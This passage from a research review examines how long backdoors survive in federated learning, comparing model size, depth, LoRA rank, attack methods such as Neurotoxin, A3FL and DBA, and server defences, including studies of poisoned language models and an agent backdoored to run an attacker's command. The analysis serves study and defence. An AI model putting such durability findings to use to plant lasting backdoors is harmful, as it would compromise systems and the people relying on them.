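Backdoors lasted 5 to 15 times as long in GPT-2 as in the LSTM, even though the attack on GPT-2 was less than a third as long. Without a defence, the baseline's attack success rate stayed above 50% for 355 rounds in GPT-2, but in the LSTM it stayed above even 3% for only 36 rounds. The GPT-2 count may include the 30 attack rounds, but subtracting them still leaves a ninefold difference. Neurotoxin lasted 391 rounds in GPT-2, only 10% longer than the baseline, which agrees with the small gain Zhang and colleagues found.

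This comparison still does not isolate model size. Choe and colleagues trained the LSTM from scratch but started from a pretrained GPT-2, and they used triggers about nationalities for the LSTM and about skin colour for GPT-2. In Zhang and colleagues' LSTM experiments, the skin-colour backdoor lasted up to twice as long as the nationality backdoor after an attack of the same length, so the triggers could explain a small part of the gap. GPT-2 had also not fully converged when the attack began. In a run without an attack, its accuracy rose from 20.0% to 23.3% while the other runs were under attack.

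The clipping limits suggest that GPT-2 also changed more slowly. Choe and colleagues limited the length of updates to 3.0 for the LSTM and 0.3 for GPT-2, the values that best separated benign updates from malicious ones. An update of length $L$ spread evenly over $n$ parameters changes each of them by $L/\sqrt{n}$. At the limit, this is about 0.00095 for the LSTM and 0.000027 for GPT-2, a ratio of 35. GPT-2's larger number of parameters accounts for a factor of 3.5, and its lower limit accounts for a factor of 10.

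Choe and colleagues attribute the backdoor's durability in GPT-2 to the model's many parameters, which they think benign updates cannot easily overwrite. The shorter updates offer a different explanation, which has little to do with capacity. Although small changes per parameter can add up in a large model, because more parameters contribute to each output, a small pretrained model with equally short updates might keep a backdoor just as long.

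Research on centralised training has compared model sizes more cleanly, but with a different outcome measure. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of the same family from scratch on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared. Its final success rate was 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion.

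These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts triggers the command, so the success rate of a single attempt could be as low as 8% in the largest model. The comparison also does not separate how well each model learned the backdoor from how well the backdoor survived. Hu and colleagues could not use the ASR after pretraining to measure the backdoor's initial strength, because the models had not yet learned the format of the test conversations. After the models learned it, the largest model's ASR barely changed during the two remaining stages of clean training, going from 92.0% to 91.3% and then 92.7%.

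Backdoors in large language models can also weaken. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), another centralised study, representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning.

### Depth

Dai and Li varied the depth of an image classifier by comparing ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which belong to the same family and have 18 and 34 layers. They used the same 230-round attack with the striped-wall trigger on both networks. The table shows 40%-lifespans.

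| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 215 | 13 | −94% |
| Neurotoxin | 221 | 7 | −97% |
| Chameleon | 1,120 | 567 | −49% |

The deeper network also has about twice as many parameters, so this result is the opposite of the one for GPT-2. It shows that a larger network does not always preserve a backdoor better. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of parameters. Doing so would require a third network with 18 wider layers and as many parameters as ResNet-34.

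A lifespan of 7 or 13 rounds could also mean that the backdoor was weak when the attacker left. A deeper network may need more poisoned updates to learn the same backdoor, and 230 rounds may have been enough for the shallower network but not the deeper one. A high ASR at the end of the attack would not rule this out. A better test would compare the backdoor loss in the two networks, or extend the attack on ResNet-34 until further poisoning no longer lengthened the lifespan.

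With the more varied racing-stripe trigger, the Chameleon backdoor lasted longer in ResNet-34 than in the shallower ResNet-18. Dai and Li suggest that deeper networks are better at giving poisoned images embeddings similar to those of birds and unlike those of ordinary cars.

This could also explain why Chameleon's backdoor lost less of its lifespan than the other attacks' did on the striped-wall trigger. Chameleon trains the network to separate the embeddings, while ordinary poisoned training rewards only the right label and may leave the extra ability unused. But this explanation is incomplete, because Chameleon's striped-wall backdoor still lost half its lifespan. With one run per network, some of the difference between the two triggers may be due to chance.

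### Trainable parameters

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), clients can train a small part of a model whose total size hardly changes. The method freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If $W_0$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times n$, where $r$ is the LoRA rank. A $768 \times 768$ matrix has 589,824 entries, but at rank 2, $A$ and $B$ have only 3,072 in total.

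Vuillod and colleagues applied LoRA to two matrices in each of the 12 attention blocks of their vision transformer. At rank 2, clients trained 81,400 of the model's 85.9 million parameters, less than 0.1%. Calculating from the rank gives about 300,000 trainable parameters at rank 8 and 1.2 million at rank 32. Clean accuracy on the satellite images was about 97% at every rank and with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. Because the models are similarly accurate on the main task and share the same pretraining, the comparison avoids a problem with the GPT-2 tests.

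The effect of rank depended on how long the attacker participated. With a 30-round attack window, backdoors faded sooner at lower ranks. The 60%-lifespan of the trigger-tuning attack A3FL was 400 rounds at rank 32 but only 90 at rank 8. With a 200-round window, backdoors lasted longer at lower ranks. The baseline backdoor lasted about 330 rounds with full fine-tuning, 760 at rank 32, 970 at rank 8 and more than 1,500 at rank 2.

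Slow injection explains the result for the short window. With no limit on the attack's length, the baseline took 30 rounds to reach 95% ASR at rank 32 and 53 rounds at rank 2. A 30-round window therefore ended before the rank-2 model had fully learned the backdoor, and its ASR was 83%, compared with 87% at rank 8 and 92% at rank 32. The rank-2 model also learned the main task more slowly, reaching 95% clean accuracy in 12 rounds, compared with 6 at rank 32. After 200 rounds, the backdoor was well established at every rank, and how quickly it faded mattered more.

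#### Why low-rank backdoors fade slowly

Vuillod and colleagues attribute the slow fading to slower change in the model. Every 50 rounds, they calculated the standard deviation of the parameter changes:

$$\sigma = \operatorname{std}(\theta^t - \theta^{t-50})$$

After round 500, $\sigma$ averaged about 0.000025 at rank 2. Compared with full fine-tuning, it was roughly 50 times lower at rank 2 and about 10 times lower at rank 32. The models that changed most also lost their backdoors soonest.

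Freezing parameters could produce much of this difference by itself. It is unclear from the formula whether $\sigma$ includes the frozen parameters, whose changes are all zero. If it does, and the trainable parameters move as much as they would in full fine-tuning, $\sigma$ falls by a factor of about 32 at rank 2 and 8.5 at rank 32, close to the measured factors. The trainable parameters, the only ones in which the attacker could have stored the backdoor, might then be changing almost as fast as in full fine-tuning.

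This is a problem for the simplest account of overwriting, in which sharing parameters is enough to erase a backdoor. At rank 2, the attacker and the benign clients all train the same 81,400 parameters, so the attacker has few places to put a backdoor that benign training will leave alone. If the account were right, backdoors should fade quickly at low ranks. Perhaps benign updates change these parameters in directions that hardly affect the backdoor, or the model has few ways to lose the backdoor without also losing clean accuracy.

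Other evidence does suggest that the low-rank model's behaviour changes more slowly. Vuillod and colleagues plotted the features that the model computes just before its final layer. At the end of the attack, poisoned images clustered near the attacker's target class, both at rank 2 and with full fine-tuning. A thousand rounds later, the cluster was still there at rank 2, but in the fully fine-tuned model the poisoned images had returned to their original classes. Periodically resetting a few LoRA parameters, which forces clients to retrain them, made the rank-2 backdoor fade within a few hundred rounds.

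#### Other datasets and attack settings

Vuillod and colleagues repeated the 200-round attack on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On the satellite images, they also varied the number of malicious clients and the share of poisoned images. The table shows the baseline's 60%-lifespan.

| Dataset and attackers | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
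| Satellite images, 5 clients, 25% poisoned | 330 | 767 | 960 | >1,500 |
| Satellite images, 5 clients, 50% poisoned | 367 | 756 | 886 | 1,166 |
| Satellite images, 5 clients, 100% poisoned | 374 | 751 | 909 | >1,500 |
| Satellite images, 2 clients, 25% poisoned | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |
| Satellite images, 10 clients, 25% poisoned | 363 | 812 | 982 | 1,254 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 clients, 25% poisoned | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |
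| GTSRB, 5 clients, 25% poisoned | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |

The order is the same in all seven rows, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect varies widely, though. On CIFAR-10, any use of LoRA more than doubled the lifespan, but lowering the rank from 32 to 2 added only 30 rounds. The exact ratios are uncertain because the paper may not measure every lifespan from the end of the attack.

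With two malicious clients, the effect of rank almost disappeared. The attackers needed 88 rounds to reach an ASR of 95% at rank 32 and 186 at rank 2, so the rank-2 backdoor reached that level only 14 rounds before the 200-round window closed. Its weaker start probably cancelled out most of the benefit of slower fading. The window was therefore too short for two malicious clients, though it was long enough for five.

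Individual lifespans also vary considerably. At rank 2, the backdoor lasted 1,166 rounds when half of the attackers' images were poisoned, but more than 1,500 when a quarter or all of them were. There is no obvious reason for the middle share to produce the shortest lifespan, so a gap of several hundred rounds at this rank may be due to chance.

The team found the same effect of rank in the Swin Transformer, another image model. When they applied LoRA to more layers of the original model, clients trained about six times as many parameters, and backdoors faded sooner. The rank had not changed, which suggests that rank matters partly because it limits how many parameters clients can train. However, the choice of layers also changed, and lifespans were less stable in this version.

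#### Centralised studies of low-rank training

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, also found that backdoors survive clean training better under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. They planted backdoors in three pretrained language models, then trained them on clean data for other tasks. With a rare word as the trigger, the ASR in one model, RoBERTa, after training on film reviews was 13.8% with full fine-tuning and 99.7% with LoRA. But on a task about grammatical sentences, full fine-tuning left the ASR above 98% in every test.

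Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails to outweigh the backdoor mainly because its corrections are too weak compared with the pretrained weights and too poorly aligned with the clean task, not because their rank is low. When they multiplied the finished correction by a large enough factor, the ASR dropped sharply, although the rank had not changed. Very large factors also reduced clean accuracy.

Luong and Chen's explanation may not carry over to the federated experiments. In their tests, the backdoor is in the frozen weights, which LoRA can counteract but not change, whereas in Vuillod and colleagues' tests it is in the LoRA matrices, which benign clients keep training.

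Forgetting does not always depend on rank, either. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when successive tasks changed the model in sufficiently unrelated directions. It suggests that the gradients had an effective rank close to 1 whatever the nominal rank, so a higher rank gave training little extra freedom. The small differences between ranks on CIFAR-10 could have a similar cause, but nobody has measured the effective rank of the updates in that experiment.

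### Federated language models with billions of parameters

There is little evidence on how long backdoors last in the language models that organisations now fine-tune. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence paper, still describes the impact of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as "underexplored". The largest model Choe and colleagues tested, T5, has 220 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of a seven-billion-parameter model.

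*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied two models of that larger size, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Ten clients spent 100 rounds training them to answer questions, using LoRA at rank 4. All the clients followed the protocol, but some of their data was poisoned, as could happen if they trained on text from untrusted public sources. With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR was between 92.8% and 99.5%.

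The paper describes a "decay phase", but this does not mean that the backdoor fades. It refers to a measure of how much of each combined update $\Delta$ points in the backdoor's direction:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P\Delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $P\Delta$ is the part of the update in that direction, which Zhao and colleagues estimate from the difference between the average updates of clients with and without poisoned data. If this part has length 3 and the rest of the update has length 4, the ratio is 0.56. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on triggered inputs is small and poisoned examples hardly change the model. $P\Delta$ might then shrink to length 0.4 while the rest stays at 4, which lowers the ratio to 0.01 even though the ASR remains high.

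The poisoned data also stayed in the clients' training sets throughout, so the experiment had no benign-only rounds. It shows that attackers can plant backdoors in large federated language models without controlling any client, but not how long they last after the poisoned data is removed.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) comes closer to measuring durability. It studies federated question answering where the attacker is the server and clients can train the finished model further on their own clean data. Each step of this further training used five question-answer pairs, and more steps gradually weakened the backdoor. A single client does this training after the federated process has ended, so the number of steps cannot be converted into benign-only rounds.

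### A controlled test of size

A controlled test would compare models of one family with the same pretraining data, as Hu and colleagues did, but add federated rounds with only benign clients. The clients' data, triggers and tokenisation would stay the same, and the attack would start only after all the models had stopped improving on the main task. To separate the three meanings of size, researchers would vary width at a fixed depth, depth at a fixed number of parameters, and the number of trainable parameters in one fixed model.

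The attack would need two versions. In one, every model would receive the same number of malicious updates, to show what an attacker with limited access gains from a larger model. In the other, the attack would continue until every model had the same backdoor loss, not just the same ASR. Both are necessary because Vuillod and colleagues found that low rank helps the attacker in a long window but hurts in a short one.

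Learning rates and clipping limits should also be set separately for each model. Vuillod and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, and the low-rank models learned more slowly. Tuning the rate so that all models learn the main task equally fast would show whether rank has any effect beyond changing the learning speed. The clipping limit should shorten the same share of benign updates in every model, because a limit that barely affects one model's updates could severely shorten another's.

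Finally, researchers should record how much each model's predictions on a fixed set of clean inputs change during the benign-only rounds, since this is easier to compare across model sizes than distances between parameters. If a backdoor survives more rounds in a larger model but disappears after the same amount of change in predictions, the larger model is changing more slowly. If the backdoor also survives more change, size itself probably protects it.

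## Independent re-tests and matched comparisons

Most re-tests of a durable attack come from teams proposing a rival attack, who have more reason to tune their own method than the one they compare it with. Neurotoxin outlasts the baseline in only some of these re-tests. A3FL's backdoor usually lasts, but this may be because the model learns it quickly. Most of the reported advantage of distributed attacks comes from additional malicious updates.

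### Re-tests of Neurotoxin

The table compares Neurotoxin with ordinary poisoning in experiments by three other teams. Lifespans are in rounds.

| Re-test | Measure | Baseline | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Li, bicycle on a black background | 50%-lifespan | 133 | 112 |
| Dai and Li, car in front of a striped wall | 40%-lifespan | 215 | 221 |
| Dai and Li, faint noise over the whole image | 50%-lifespan | 40 | 60 |
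| Dai and Li, pixel pattern that works only on some classes | 50%-lifespan | 627 | 949 |
| Choe and colleagues, LSTM on Reddit | 3%-lifespan | 36 | 118 |
| Lian and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ASR after 100 benign-only rounds | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Lian and colleagues, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | ASR after 100 benign-only rounds | 23.7% | 18.9% |

The bicycle result is weak evidence against Neurotoxin, because a gap of 21 rounds could be chance. When Dai and Li divided the data among clients less evenly, Neurotoxin's lifespan rose from 112 rounds to 230 and 214, while Anticipate's fell from 229 to 193 and 137. They report no baseline for the less even data, so it is unclear whether Neurotoxin beat ordinary poisoning there.

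Wen and colleagues tested Neurotoxin with an attacker that took part in random rounds. The backdoor outlasted the baseline's but was slow to take hold. Adding Neurotoxin's mask to Anticipate also slowed Anticipate considerably, although the two versions ended at similar success rates. The published method computes the mask from the previous round's update, which a randomly selected attacker rarely has, so the team estimated it from the attacker's own clean data. This estimate is realistic, but it may predict other clients' changes less well than the published method.

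In the test by Lian and colleagues, the server selected a single attacker about 20 times over 200 rounds. Neurotoxin trailed the plain attack in all five seeds on both CIFAR-10 networks. Neurotoxin injected its backdoor more slowly, which explains part of the gap. On ResNet-18, its attack success rate (ASR) was 43.2% when the attack ended, against 51.5% for the plain attack. But its backdoor was also no more durable, keeping 31% of its initial ASR over the next 100 rounds, against 33% for the plain attack.

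Lian and colleagues warn that their version may perform worse than a tuned original. They masked 5% of the coordinates and took the other settings from the plain attack. The best masking ratio varied between triggers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so a ratio that suits one task may fail on another. Lian and colleagues also list predicting benign changes from the previous global update as a limitation, but the published algorithm does the same.

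The number of malicious updates matters too. In the main experiments by Qin and colleagues, the server selected the Neurotoxin attacker fewer than ten times in a 50-round window, compared with 40 consecutive rounds in the original Reddit attack. The attack worked much better when they doubled the window and raised the number of malicious clients to ten. They credit the longer window, but the expected number of malicious updates rose 20-fold, from 5 to 100, and the longer window accounts for only a factor of two.

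Neurotoxin's backdoor can fade even after a long attack. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers could take part for 400 rounds while the server used FLAME, which filters and clips updates and adds noise. After they left, the success rates of Neurotoxin and plain poisoning both declined gradually.

The original results may also be too favourable. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that Neurotoxin used the same dataset to plant and test the backdoor. The ASR therefore partly measures how well the model has memorised particular poisoned examples. This inflates the baseline's score too, so the absolute lifespans are more doubtful than the comparison between the two attacks.

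In the original experiments on Neurotoxin and Chameleon, all malicious clients trained on the same data, which Dao and colleagues identify as another condition that favoured the attacks. Both attacks were less effective when each malicious client had its own data. Dao and colleagues attribute Neurotoxin's weaker results to the clients using different masks, so that together they change more of the parameters that benign clients also use. This assumes that each client calculates its mask from its own data, because a mask based on the last global update would be the same for every client in a round.

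### A3FL and the length of the attack

A3FL has remained durable in tests by rival teams. In *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), its ASR was still above 90% about 900 rounds after a 100-round attack window, while the other existing attacks faded quickly. *SPA* reports the same contrast. But *Infighting in the Dark* studies several attackers who plant backdoors with different targets in one model, and it attributes the quick fading to conflict between them, so its results don't isolate the effect of benign training.

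Vuillod and colleagues found that A3FL's lead depended on the length of the attack. They compared four attacks on their vision transformer: A3FL, Neurotoxin, the baseline and DBA, which splits the trigger among malicious clients. With full fine-tuning and a 30-round attack window, A3FL lasted longest, and DBA and Neurotoxin slightly outlasted the baseline. With a 200-round window, A3FL lost its advantage and DBA did particularly well. With LoRA at rank 2, both DBA and Neurotoxin did worse than the baseline.

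The team concludes that A3FL lasts long in short tests because it injects its backdoor quickly, not because it resists benign training better. The injection times support this most clearly at rank 2, where A3FL took 28 rounds to reach an ASR of 95% and the other attacks took 51 to 53. A 30-round window was therefore just long enough for A3FL but too short for the others. With full fine-tuning, the gap was only three rounds (26 for A3FL and 29 for the baseline), but it may still matter because the baseline's ASR began to rise only around round 15.

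Fast injection may not explain the original A3FL results, which came from a different kind of network. In those results, A3FL's lead over a version without the adversarial copy of the model grew between 500 and 1,000 benign-only rounds. This suggests that the copy slowed the backdoor's fading, although the full attack may also have left a stronger backdoor at the start of those rounds.

Dao and colleagues found that an error in A3FL's official code allowed triggered images to take values from −2 to 2, although they give the valid range as 0 to 1. The attack became much less effective when they corrected the error. A re-test that reused the original code could therefore reproduce A3FL's durability without showing that valid images would have the same effect.

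### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

The original DBA experiments compared a single attacker with the complete trigger to four attackers who each had one piece of it. The four attackers also sent more malicious updates, so the comparison could not show whether splitting the trigger helped. Lian and colleagues separated the two factors by adding a group of four attackers who all used the complete trigger. Every version had the same clients, data and selection sequence for a given seed, and 100 benign-only rounds followed the attack.

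The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five seeds. The trigger was four short bars close together in one corner of the image.

| Attack | End of attack | After 100 benign-only rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, complete trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four attackers, complete trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
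| Four attackers, two overlapping pieces each | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Increasing the number of attackers from one to four raised the later attack success rate (ASR) by 36.0 points, while splitting the trigger among those four attackers lowered it by 9.6 points. The single attacker's backdoor kept a third of its initial ASR and the four attackers' backdoor kept 61%, so the additional updates improved persistence as well as initial strength.

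The team then partly reproduced DBA's own setting, in which attackers send scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 benign-only rounds, four attackers who each injected one piece of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of one attacker who injected the complete trigger once, which matches DBA's reported advantage. But four attackers who each injected the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. One attacker who injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the complete trigger and was 6.7 points ahead of the four who split it. Most of DBA's advantage therefore came from injecting four times rather than once.

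Splitting the trigger can still help if the pieces are far apart. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the complete one in every seed and was 16.6 points ahead after 100 benign-only rounds. It had led by 7.1 points when the attack ended, so it also faded more slowly. The team does not know whether the distance between the pieces or their corner positions made the difference.

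#### FCBA's persistence

FCBA, which gives 14 clients different combinations of four trigger pieces, has some of the strongest persistence claims among distributed attacks. Liu and colleagues report its attack success rates (ASRs) after 120 rounds with only benign clients.

| Dataset | FCBA | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Traffic signs | 57.8% | 1.0% |

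Liu and colleagues matched FCBA and DBA on the total number of altered pixels, but not on the number of malicious updates, which was 14 for FCBA and four for DBA. On CIFAR-10, each FCBA client poisoned 2 images in a batch of 64, with an average of two trigger pieces per image, and each DBA client poisoned 14 images with one piece each. FCBA therefore spread the same number of altered pixels over 3.5 times as many updates.

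Control experiments suggest that the combinations also help the backdoor last. DBA lasted longer when its four clients made a total of 14 injections, but FCBA still did better. Lian and colleagues found a similar but modest benefit when they compared 14 attackers using different combinations with 14 using the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10, the combinations were 9.1 points ahead after 100 benign-only rounds, while using 14 attackers instead of one added 58.2 points.

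### BackFed's common protocol

Dao and colleagues ran several attacks under the same protocol. Ten per cent of the clients were malicious, and the server selected clients at random. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds with only benign clients. The table shows results under FedAvg for CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. The ASR is the average over the last 30 attack rounds, and the lifespan uses a 50% threshold.

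| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST ASR | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| DBA | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The lifespans of 299 rounds are lower bounds, because the experiment ended there. A lifespan of zero means that the backdoor was too weak when the attack ended, not that it faded quickly. The edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, for example, never exceeded 50.5%. DBA did better when Dao and colleagues made its attackers take part together, as in the original experiments.

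IBA's 299 rounds on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that a stored backdoor survived. Its trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had poisoned anything, which is direct evidence that adversarial examples account for a large part of IBA's success. The ASR could therefore stay above 50% even if benign training removed the whole backdoor.

The fixed pattern lasted surprisingly long on CIFAR-10, given that its ASR was only eight points above the threshold when the attack ended. A low server learning rate may explain this. The server multiplies the average update by this rate, $\eta$, before adding it to the model. Dao and colleagues found that a rate of 0.1 slowed the injection of a fixed-pattern backdoor but made it last longer, while higher rates had the opposite effect. They used 0.1 for server methods that have such a rate, apparently including FedAvg. If benign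 updates stayed the same, 263 rounds at 0.1 would move the model only about as far as 26 rounds at a rate of 1. The pattern lasted a much shorter time on FEMNIST, so other conditions matter too.

#### Text backdoors that barely faded

Dao and colleagues found even less fading with model replacement on two text tasks, next-word prediction on Reddit and sentiment classification on Sentiment140. After 200 attack rounds, the attack success rate stayed above 95% for all 200 benign-only rounds. On Reddit, it fell by less than one percentage point over the last 50 rounds.

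The Reddit result is very different from two earlier ones. The table compares the conditions, using the baseline attack for the earlier studies. The number of updates in the last row assumes random selection.

| Experiment | Malicious updates | Share of updates during attack | Treatment of updates | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, nationality triggers | 40 | 10% | Clipped | ASR below 50% after 11 rounds |
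| Wen and colleagues, restaurant trigger | 50 | 1% | Clipped | Average ASR of 11.0% |
| Dao and colleagues, restaurant trigger | About 2,000 | 10% | Scaled up | ASR above 95% for 200 rounds |

The trigger alone cannot explain the contrast, since Wen et al. and Dao et al. used almost the same phrase about pasta from Astoria. The number and size of the malicious updates are more likely causes. The attackers in *BackFed* sent 40 to 50 times as many updates as those in the other two experiments, and scaling gave each update more weight. They also poisoned all their training examples and attacked only after 5,000 clean rounds, when benign updates are usually small.

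No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. *BackFed* shows only that the backdoor survived 200 rounds after an unusually heavy attack. If attackers controlled 0.01% of the phones in a network that sampled 100 phones per round, they would need about 200,000 rounds to submit 2,000 malicious updates.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Lian and colleagues found no distributed-attack study that reported a comparison with Neurotoxin, Chameleon or IBA under a matched schedule. A fair comparison would start every attack from the same saved model, with the same benign clients and selection sequence. It would also use the same number of clients per round, clipping limit and server learning rate.

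In a matched comparison, each attack's malicious updates should arrive in the same rounds and carry the same weight in the average. Matching only the number of malicious clients is not enough, because random selection determines how often they take part. An equal number of updates favours attacks that implant a backdoor quickly, so a second test should continue each attack until all the backdoors reach the same loss on triggered inputs.

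A fair comparison also requires tuning each method equally. Lian and colleagues first tuned the amount of local training only for attackers with the complete trigger, and the split trigger trailed by up to 56.1 points on two small networks. The split trigger matched or exceeded the complete one on average when they tuned the amount separately for each method.

Researchers should keep the trigger's size and position fixed unless they are testing the effect of changing them. They should also decide whether malicious clients share data. The test images must be separate from those used to plant the backdoor. An attack that tunes its trigger also needs the clean-model control described earlier.

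Finally, researchers should use the same length of benign-only period for every attack and report results for each of several paired seeds. The per-seed results show whether a low average comes from backdoors that faded or from injections that failed.

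## Server-side measures and deployed systems

A server can shorten a backdoor's lifespan by weakening malicious updates as they arrive, so that less of the backdoor enters the global model, or by speeding up forgetting after the attacker has left. Some measures do both. In most experiments the server uses these measures throughout training, so a shorter lifespan could be due to either effect or both.

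### Blocking injection

Most measures that block backdoor injection compare the clients' updates with one another. Krum and Multi-Krum keep only the updates closest to the others, while FLAME groups updates by similarity and rejects outliers before it clips the remaining updates and adds noise. With FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that resemble its own update.

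Lian and colleagues tested several of these measures against four attackers who all used the complete trigger. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of the attack.

| Server measure | Malicious updates accepted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| Clipping and weak noise | 100% | 71.5% | 86.6% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 63.5% | 20.6% | 86.5% |
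| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 9.4% | 84.5% |

FLTrust accepted almost two-thirds of the malicious updates and FLAME about a fifth, yet the ASR was lower with FLTrust, probably because it gave the accepted updates little weight. These runs show how well each measure blocks injection, but not how long the remaining backdoor lasts.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) also track each client over time in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*. Their server scores each update by how much it stands out from the rest and combines this score with the client's reputation, which rises with honest participation and falls after suspicious updates. On two traffic-sign datasets, the ASR was between about 1% and 11%, compared with 23% to 76% under two other defences. Reputation is less useful in a phone network, where each client takes part only a few times.

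### Lifespans under defence

Dai and Li measured how long the bicycle backdoor lasts on CIFAR-100 when the server uses such measures. The server clipped updates in every case. The table gives 50%-lifespans in rounds. Dashes mark missing lifespans, and for Anticipate, a dash means the attack failed to insert the backdoor.

| Server measure | Chameleon | Anticipate | Neurotoxin | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
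| Clipping only | 661 | 229 | 112 | 133 |
| Clipping and weak noise | 150 | 68 | 47 | – |
| Clipping and Krum | 72 | – | 53 | 57 |
| Clipping and FLAME | 102 | – | 30 | 17 |

Chameleon's backdoor still lasted longest in every comparison, but its lifespan fell by 77% to 89%. Under Krum, it outlasted the baseline by only 15 rounds.

Krum may speed up the forgetting of a backdoor as well as block its injection. After the attacker leaves, the server still adopts one client's update each round instead of averaging ten. Averaging would shrink the random differences between clients by a factor of about three, but Krum leaves them at full size, so the model moves more each round. If drift erases backdoors, this extra movement should make them disappear sooner.

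Krum also greatly reduces clean accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and uneven data, clean accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging or norm clipping, 86.2% with Multi-Krum, 64.1% with CRFL (the method whose bound shrinks with every clean round) and 46.9% with Krum.

#### Why noise costs Neurotoxin more

Zhang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the Reddit model. This is far less noise than a formal privacy guarantee requires, and it did not reduce clean accuracy. The lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor fell 41%, from 70 rounds to 41, while the baseline's fell 24%, from 17 rounds to 13.

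One explanation for why noise affects Neurotoxin more than the baseline attack is that the two store their backdoors in different parameters. The noise affects all parameters equally, but benign clients already disturb the ones that hold the baseline's backdoor, so a little noise adds relatively little disturbance. Neurotoxin uses parameters that benign clients seldom change, so the same noise greatly increases the disturbance to its backdoor.

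A simple calculation illustrates this, assuming that lifespan is inversely proportional to the total disturbance per round and that the noise adds one unit. The measured lifespans then fit if benign training disturbs the baseline's backdoor by 3.25 units per round and Neurotoxin's by 1.41. The noise increases the disturbance by 31% for the baseline and 71% for Neurotoxin. By these values, Neurotoxin's backdoor should last 2.3 times as long as the baseline's without noise, but it lasted 4.1 times as long. Using parameters that benign training changes less may therefore explain only part of Neurotoxin's advantage, although the baseline's lifespan changed by only four rounds, which is too little to support a precise estimate.

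Dai and Li's results show the same pattern. Without noise, Chameleon lasted longest, followed by Anticipate and then Neurotoxin. Weak noise shortened their lifespans by 77%, 70% and 58%, respectively. Whatever makes a backdoor fade slowly, a fixed amount of extra disturbance seems to have a larger effect when there was little disturbance before.

### Aggregation methods that slow forgetting

Some training methods can make a backdoor last longer. With the most evenly divided data, FedProx more than doubled the lifespan of Chameleon's backdoor, from 661 rounds to 1,522. Each client $k$ minimises its usual loss $L_k$ plus a penalty on its distance from the global model $w_t$:

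$$L_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

A larger $\mu$ keeps benign updates shorter. This stabilises training when clients have different data, but it can also preserve a backdoor.

Neurotoxin's results are less consistent. Its lifespan rose from 112 rounds under FedAvg to 472 under FedProx when the data was most evenly distributed, and from 214 to 250 when it was least evenly distributed. In the intermediate setting, it fell from 230 to 187.

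In their surveillance experiments, Kaur and colleagues found little difference between FedAvg and FedProx when they counted every round with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 25%. After sparse attacks, the average was 336 rounds under FedAvg and 308 under FedProx. After continuous attacks, it was 301 under FedAvg and 316 under FedProx. The ASR took much longer to settle below 25% under FedProx after continuous attacks, but it also fluctuated more, which can delay settling even if the backdoor is no stronger.

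### Resetting parameters

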